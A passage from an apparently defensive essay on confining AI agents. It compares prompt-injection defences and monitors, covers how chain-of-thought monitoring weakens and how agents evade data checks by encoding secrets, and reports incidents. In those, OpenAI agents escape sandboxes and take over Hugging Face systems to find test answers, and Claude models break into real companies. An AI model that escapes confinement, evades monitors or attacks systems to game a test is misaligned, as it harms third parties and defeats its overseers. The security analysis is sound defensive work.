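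AutoDojo, an extension of AgentDojo, tests this by using a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. Hempel and colleagues compare results for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Mark untrusted text as data | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Repeat the user's request after untrusted text | 36.3% | 59.6% |
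| Trained detector for injections | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Kairos | 8.8% | 65.3% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% |

Kairos and Progent, which control the agent's actions, did better than the defences that only change or scan what the agent reads. Both still use a language model for part of the work. The attacker in this test learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, so an attacker who knew how the defences worked could probably succeed more often.

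The evidence on auto mode is mixed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with auto mode on. But the attacks had been optimised against Opus 4.7, an older model, and only 0.09% of them succeeded against the newer models even without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, later that month, the security researcher Rehberger published attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode. Each attack was run only five times and succeeded in three or four of those runs.

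Developers can also adapt their defenses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also caught more of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen. A determined attacker can then look for attacks that the improved version misses.

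### Kairos: holding an action before judging it

Kairos uses a trained model only for cases that its fixed rules leave open, and it postpones the decision where it can. The agent runs in a virtual machine. Its file changes go into a separate layer, and its network requests go through a proxy that can decrypt them. For each effect, the monitor makes one of three decisions:

```
refuse    if a rule forbids the effect
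release   if the values that steer it come from trusted sources
          and its data may go to that destination
defer     otherwise
```

The values that determine an effect include the recipient of a message, the address a request is sent to and the command to run. An email may quote untrusted text, for example, but its recipient must come from a trusted source, such as the user's request.

In the hook example, the instruction comes from an untrusted guide, so Kairos defers the change. The agent sees the hook as installed and continues working. When the agent later saves its changes, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, but the policy blocks the request. A judge, which Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, then reviews the deferred change together with what happened next, and discards the hook. If the hook had only checked the layout of the code,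 the judge could have released it.

Some effects are easier to hold than others. Kairos can keep a file change in the separate layer for as long as necessary. If the agent posts a message to a website, Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a provisional reply. But if the agent needs the real response, for example to fetch a web page, the judge has to decide immediately.

Later actions may depend on a held one, so Kairos holds them too and then carries them out or discards them together. If the judge refuses, Kairos discards the changes and notifies the agent, because the agent's model will otherwise continue as if they had taken effect. Kairos can enforce more kinds of rule than the monitors in Schneider's proof because it can hold an action and carry it out later, while those monitors can only halt a run.

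The judge can be a person, a program or a language model. It can release only what the policy has deferred, never what a rule forbids. Kairos treats an unreadable answer as a refusal. Confinement doesn't depend on the judge, because every effect has to pass through the monitor whatever the judge decides. Hempel and colleagues therefore place the judge outside the TCB for confinement.

For authorisation, however, the judge is trusted in Wagner's sense, because it can let a theft through. Hempel and colleagues accept that the judge will sometimes be wrong, and offer measurements of its decisions instead of a guarantee. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, they found:

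| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL, with its data policies | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos, refusing every deferred effect | No measurable difference from Kairos with a judge | 42.7% |
| Kairos, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Adding the judge doubled the number of completed tasks without a measurable increase in successful attacks. In ordinary runs, the policy's fixed rules released 83% of effects without consulting the judge, and the judge wrongly refused only one of the rest. Consulting the judge increased token use by 17.7%.

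Kairos did less well on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to keep changing its plan. It reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed during attacks also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Task completion fell most when the agent had to continue past two or more held effects.

The adaptive attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, such as Alice's emailed list of jobs. The judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. A stricter judge would stop these attacks, but it would also keep the agent from doing what some users want.

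All these benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues passed the simulated tool calls to Kairos through an adapter. The benchmarks therefore tested Kairos's decisions but not its virtual machine. At the real boundary, the monitor would receive file operations and network requests instead of named tool calls, so the judge would have to infer more of their meaning.

### Agents that disguise data

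Kairos can't follow data through the agent's model. It compares outgoing text with the text the agent has read, ignoring capitalization and spaces. If the agent encodes a private key in different characters, the comparison won't detect it.

Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent may obey an injection completely but will not deliberately change data to hide where it came from. If Kairos fails to recognise a trusted address, it merely sends the request to the judge. If it fails to recognise a secret, and the rules allow public data to go to that destination, the secret can leave without review. Confinement is the only protection that still works against an agent that disguises data.

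This is a strong assumption, because an attacker can ask an agent to encode data as easily as to send it. The malicious prompt in Anthropic's exercise included an instruction for Claude to encode the credentials before sending them. Labels based on everything the agent has read, as in Tether, don't depend on recognising the text, but they block more harmless work.

### Watching everything alongside the rules

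A judge that sees only deferred actions will miss harm that the rules allow, such as a false summary of a job interview. This is one reason to have a monitor watch everything. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, argues more generally in its *Technical primer* (2026) that effective monitoring lets people detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The intervention can then be automatic or follow a human review.

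Such a monitor can be limited to blocking actions or raising alarms, with no power to release anything. An attacker who deceives it then still has to get past the fixed rules. The main drawbacks are false alarms and the extra access to private data that the monitor needs.

OpenAI plans to monitor all work in which its models can use tools. Its monitors check the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem) for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get round safeguards. The most serious alarms page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

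OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It also says that "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. Both claims come from looking back at a known incident, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after it knew what the agents had done. An early warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

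Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AISI, December 2026).

OpenAI's own research supports a similar view. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better before further training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what its written reasoning contains, as can training on text from other models. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

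Anthropic's auto mode doesn't have this weakness because it ignores the agent's reasoning. It can block a dangerous command even if the agent has hidden its intentions, but it may miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking commands. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary.

### Who writes the rules?

Kairos needs a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. A company with security staff can write one, but most individual users have no such help, and Yan's experiment suggests that giving them simple choices is not enough.

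The rule-setters in that experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions, about 60% of those it attempted, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people approved more of the excessive actions.

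Auto mode comes with more than twenty blocking rules in plain language, and companies can add their own. People write the rules, but a trained classifier decides whether an action falls under them. For example, Anthropic says the classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside service, but the classifier still has to identify which actions would do that.

In Progent and Sapien, the language model that writes the rules is part of the TCB for authorisation. If it grants one permission too many, ordinary code will enforce the mistake. Good test results may not reveal this, because a policy can block every attack in a benchmark and still allow other dangerous calls. As *Ajar* points out, an attack success rate records only whether the attacker's own call went through.

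A model can end up back in the TCB even if it only sorts tools into categories. Yan built a proxy in which a model reads each tool's description and labels what the tool can do. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model's labels for the type of action exactly matched human annotators' labels for 69%, and the main label matched for 90%. If the model confidently labels a deletion tool as harmless, the user's rule against deletion won't apply to that tool. The supplier of a malicious tool could also write its description to mislead the model, which Yan did not test.

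Designers can limit the damage from a badly drafted policy by controlling when the model may write and extend it, as Progent does. People can also write a few prohibitions that no drafted policy may override. Neither measure can establish that the model's first draft was right. Progent's solver can prove that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but it can't prove that the old one allowed only what the user wanted.

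## Can the mediator stay small and withstand a capable agent?

A mediator's rules can be short, but current proposals rely on much more code than the rules. Tether and Kairos both trust a computer running Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code. In 2026, AI models escaped from an OpenAI test environment through a flaw in a large commercial product. Anthropic's models reached real companies because a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. These events support making the mediator smaller and adding more layers of defence around it.

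### What each design has to trust

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a broader layer than Tether or Kairos. It also checks an agent's identity, the text the agent reads and what the agent stores in memory. The papers on all three designs list the parts that must work correctly:

| Design | Trusted parts | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel and the hardware | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly |
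| Qubes | Xen, the exposed programs in dom0 and the hardware | Hundreds of thousands of lines of C |
| Tether | The host's Linux kernel, the system-call tracer, the file overlay, the network proxy, the code that infers a command's effects, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Linux alone: over 43 million lines of source |
| Kairos | The isolation layer, the monitor and the host | The prototype's host also runs Linux |
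| AgentKernel | A registry of agents, a central program, three adapters, the kernel's eBPF subsystem and the cryptography | The main version also needs Linux |

The Linux figure comes from Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). It overstates what any one computer runs, because more than half of the code is drivers and a computer needs only the drivers for its own hardware, as Leemhuis notes in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. But even if a server used just one line in twenty, that would be about 2 million lines, several times Qubes OS's estimate of its own trusted code.

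The risk from trusted code depends on how easily attackers can reach it as well as on its size. Qubes leaves most of dom0's Linux out of its estimate of trusted code because hostile qubes can't easily reach it. The kernel that Tether trusts can't be left out for the same reason, because it also runs the agent's commands, and a hostile program can attack it directly through system calls. Sistla and colleagues exclude kernel exploits and sandbox escapes from the scope of their work. Running all of Tether inside a virtual machine would protect the rest of the computer, but an agent that took over the kernel there could still switch off Tether's monitor.

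Kairos is closer to Qubes. Its agent has its own Linux kernel inside a virtual machine, and taking over that kernel does not give it access to the monitor. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a similar sandbox for coding agents on Macs and makes the same argument for virtual machines, that an attacker has to break the program that runs the virtual machine before reaching the host. The paper adds that security also depends on how well that program is built.

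However, the trusted side of Kairos reads much more hostile input than dom0 does. A program on the host carries out every operation on the agent's working files, and a proxy decrypts every web request. Dom0 approves a file copy without reading the file. Hempel and colleagues say the monitor must be small enough to validate, but they assume it is and don't measure its size.

They also assume that the company providing the model won't help an attacker. The prototype decrypts and records traffic to that company but always lets it through. As described, it would therefore allow the attack on Claude Cowork in which files went to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The attacker needed only an ordinary customer account and no help from Anthropic.

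AgentKernel's list of trusted components is short, but those components do a lot. Before an agent runs a tool, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the tool may use. It then enforces these limits with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the kernel. Zou and colleagues name only the eBPF subsystem as trusted, but a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could let an attacker disable the checks. They exclude attacks on the host's kernel from their analysis.

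AgentKernel also relies partly on trained models. Fixed rules make most decisions about tools, but a language model decides some ambiguous cases, and another trained model checks what the agent reads for injected instructions. If these models make a mistake, the kernel's limits still apply. Zou and colleagues haven't yet machine-checked the proofs of their security properties.

### Why a short list can mislead

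*MicroHasTEE* (2026), a security system for microcontrollers, shows how much a line count depends on what the designer counts. Its central framework has 400 lines. All the code written for the system totals 4,548 lines, and the library underneath adds about 13,000 more. For simplicity, the paper excludes the C compiler, the standard C library and the linker from its count, although it acknowledges that security depends on them too.

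A designer can also make the core look smaller by moving code elsewhere. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that this improves security only if the moved code loses privileges and something checks its interactions with the core. Moving the Wi-Fi driver into sys-net meets both conditions, but a desktop moved into a qube with full administrative permissions keeps most of its privileges.

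The rule sets in these designs are still small. Tether's test policy has 24 rules, and a person can read them all. But the whole system needed to enforce the rules is not small. In Tether's case, it includes a Linux kernel that nobody can check completely.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in containers without a direct internet connection. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full ability.

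The agents still needed to install software packages, which they got from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI used it partly to keep the containers from contacting outside sites directly. Some workloads could also use a web cache, but Artifactory became the agents' main route to the outside.

Agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. There they collected login credentials that were already exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

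Other defences had worked for a time. One agent took control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory, which could fetch material from the internet.

OpenAI had already repaired Artifactory once that month. After finding that agents had gained administrator access, it took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

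Artifactory had become the mediator, but it met few of Anderson's requirements for one. It was a general-purpose product with user accounts, plugins and support for several kinds of package, so nobody could have checked it completely. Agents also gained control of it, so it wasn't tamperproof.

Capable agents also get many attempts. If each of 898 independent test runs had a 0.5% chance of getting past the mediator, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.995<sup>898</sup>, or about 99%. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in Artifactory, so a discovery by one could help the rest.

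### How Claude reached three organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April.

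Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided it. Neither company had noticed. Claude did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to get out, and it used only basic methods against the real systems.

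In four of the six runs, Claude broke into the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases, but the cases show that a model's judgement is a poor substitute for closing the connection.

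A better hypervisor would not have helped here. If an administrator connects a virtual machine to the internet, even a flawless hypervisor will correctly carry its traffic. Configuration is therefore part of the trusted computing base, although it isn't counted in lines of code, and so is the agreement between two companies about which of them will close the connection.

Testing can easily reveal a mistake like this, even when it is hard to find by reading records. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A program that tried to reach an outside website from the test machine could have revealed the open connection before the first run. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every internet route beforehand and monitor the tests as they ran.

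Defences need repeated checks because settings change. OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap, and it is building tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly.

AgentKernel limits some configuration errors in advance. If several policies apply to an agent, it gets only the permissions that all of them allow. An agent that delegates work can't pass on more than it has:

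```
permissions of the new agent ⊆ permissions of the agent that created it
```

The central program checks this against a signed record, so a carelessly written policy can't extend an agent's powers beyond what an earlier stage approved. But the rule wouldn't have closed the connection in Anthropic's tests. It works only if the agent can't bypass AgentKernel, and Zou and colleagues leave it to whoever installs the system to ensure that.

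### A smaller mediator or more layers?

One reading of the OpenAI incident is that the mediator was too big. The agents needed software packages, and a much simpler program could have stored copies of approved packages and returned the one an agent asked for. It would not need plugins or the ability to download from the internet, and agents could not write to it. Such a program could be closer in size to the 100 lines that interpret incoming files in Qubes than to a commercial package service.

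Somebody would have to choose the packages and keep them up to date, and an agent that needed an unlisted one would have to wait. That seems acceptable for a test of hacking ability, but it would be more of a nuisance for a programmer whose agent installs new libraries every day.

OpenAI drew a different lesson, that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It wants several independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Its main changes are:

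- **Virtual machines.** High-risk code from models must run inside a virtual machine that restricts access to the host.
- **Two network layers.** One set of controls operates at the sandbox and a separate set in the wider computer cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.
- **Hardened shared services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these agents can still reach. It removed Artifactory from the research environment altogether.

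Whether another control helps depends on where the designer puts it. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of defeating any one control. If two independent controls guard the same route, the agent must defeat both, and its chance of success is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If there are two routes with one control on each, the agent needs to defeat only one, and its chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75%.

OpenAI's agents had something like these two routes out. Network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agents could also get out through Artifactory. A second control on Artifactory's internet connection might have stopped them even after they had exploited the flaw, while a third control on the direct connection would have achieved nothing.

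The two readings are therefore compatible, since a designer can have few routes, put a simple mediator on each and add an independent barrier behind it. The two approaches compete mainly for time and money, because every barrier needs maintenance and correct settings. As with the Linux qubes in the airport example, the second barrier also helps less if it shares a kernel or an administrator account with the first.

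The incident gives some support for using virtual machines. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine it ran on. If they had been in a virtual machine with its own kernel, they would have needed another flaw to reach the host. But ten days earlier, an agent had taken control of a virtual machine around a sandbox, so the network controls outside that machine were still necessary.

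Detection is another layer, but it works only if people act on the alerts. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June. Staff investigated and linked it to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop.

### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic's experience suggests that using existing software for a mediator is safer than building one. Its standard components held, but the proxy it built for Cowork failed. Anthropic concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", explaining that skilled attackers had tested the standard components for years before AI agents existed.

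Tether's development fits this pattern. The researchers found gaps in their own translation code when they tested it. For example, it had missed hard links, which give a file a second name.

OpenAI's experience shows that the rule has limits, because Artifactory was an established product from an outside supplier. The users of a package service are mostly a company's own programmers, whereas cloud companies rely on hypervisors to separate customers who may attack one another. *SideKernel* notes that Amazon runs untrusted code for its Lambda and Fargate services in small virtual machines. Long use is better evidence of security if the users included attackers, but it still isn't conclusive, because the Xen flaws of November 2026 had been in the code since 2015.

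Anthropic's comparison is also uneven. The hypervisor had to isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the computer, which is much the same task for every customer. The proxy had to decide which requests were legitimate, and it failed because Anthropic had given it too simple a rule. No supplier could have known which key made an upload legitimate and which made it theft.

Designers can therefore reuse most of the confinement machinery, but they have to write at least part of the authorisation themselves. Anthropic's remedy was another custom proxy. This is a good reason to keep the custom part short and concentrate testing on it, as Anthropic did when it reviewed claude.ai before release.

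### Models that find flaws

AI models have made it harder to rely on expert review, even for a compact design. HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

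HAWK is a mathematical design, so its weakness differs from a bug in a mediator's code. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack weakened it without breaking it. But models find bugs in code too. Claude found one of the Xen flaws of November 2026, and OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory within a few weeks.

Defenders can run the same searches first. This helps a small program more than a large one, because a small program that seldom changes has a limited number of flaws to find and fix. According to Leemhuis, each new version of Linux adds an average of about 400,000 lines. At Wagner's industry rate, those lines would contain 400 to 2,000 defects before anyone looks for them. A mediator of 5,000 lines would have 5 to 25 in total.

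As with Anderson's hired attackers, a model's failure to find flaws doesn't prove that a program is safe. A stronger model released six months later may find what the first one missed. The developers of a small mediator can avoid part of this race against stronger models by proving that certain failures are impossible.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Language models also reduce the work such proofs take. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, whereas a language model wrote the proofs of Tether's seven security properties for Lean to check. If a property doesn't hold, the model can look for a sequence of actions that violates it, and Lean can check that sequence too.

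One of these properties is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, meaning the text its model has read. In Tether's notation, T is the label of that text, and σ(r) is the label of a file or network address r. The main part of the argument shows that T never rises above Sensitive:

1. At the start, T ⊑ Sensitive. This is an assumption.
2. Only two kinds of action can change T: reading from a file and receiving data from the network. Both change it to T ⊔ σ(r).
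3. The policy allows these actions only if σ(r) ⊑ Sensitive.
4. If T and σ(r) are both at most Sensitive, so is T ⊔ σ(r). The property therefore still holds after the action.

Since no single action can break the property, no sequence of actions can, however long. Testing can't give this assurance, because it covers only the sequences that somebody tries. The full proof must also show that Secret data can't move into a file with a lower label.

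This proof is much easier than one about a kernel, because Tether's policy has 24 rules and 11 kinds of action, while seL4 has thousands of lines of C that manipulate memory. The reduction in cost for Tether therefore doesn't show how much a model would save on proving a complete mediator secure, with its hypervisor, proxy and file handling. Other researchers are trying to build something closer to a complete mediator. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) cites a £3.2 million project, led by the University of Surrey with Sheffield and Melbourne, to develop a provably secure sandbox for AI agents.

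Even a correct proof leaves several things out:

- **The starting labels.** If the user forgets to mark a file as Secret, the agent can read it and the theorem remains true.
- **The link to the real system.** The proofs don't cover Tether's translation of system calls into actions.
- **The layers underneath.** A flaw in the host's kernel or a timing leak in the processor could still defeat the policy.
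- **The choice of property.** Lean can check that Secret data stays on the local network, but not that this is the right protection for a particular company.

Writing good rules takes a long time. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. For Tether, a language model proposed changes to the policy, and the researchers checked each time that the seven properties still held. Proofs can catch a bad change before anyone installs it.

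A proof about the rules wouldn't detect a network connection that bypasses the mediator. Someone would still have to test the installed system, as Anthropic and Irregular could have done before their tests began.
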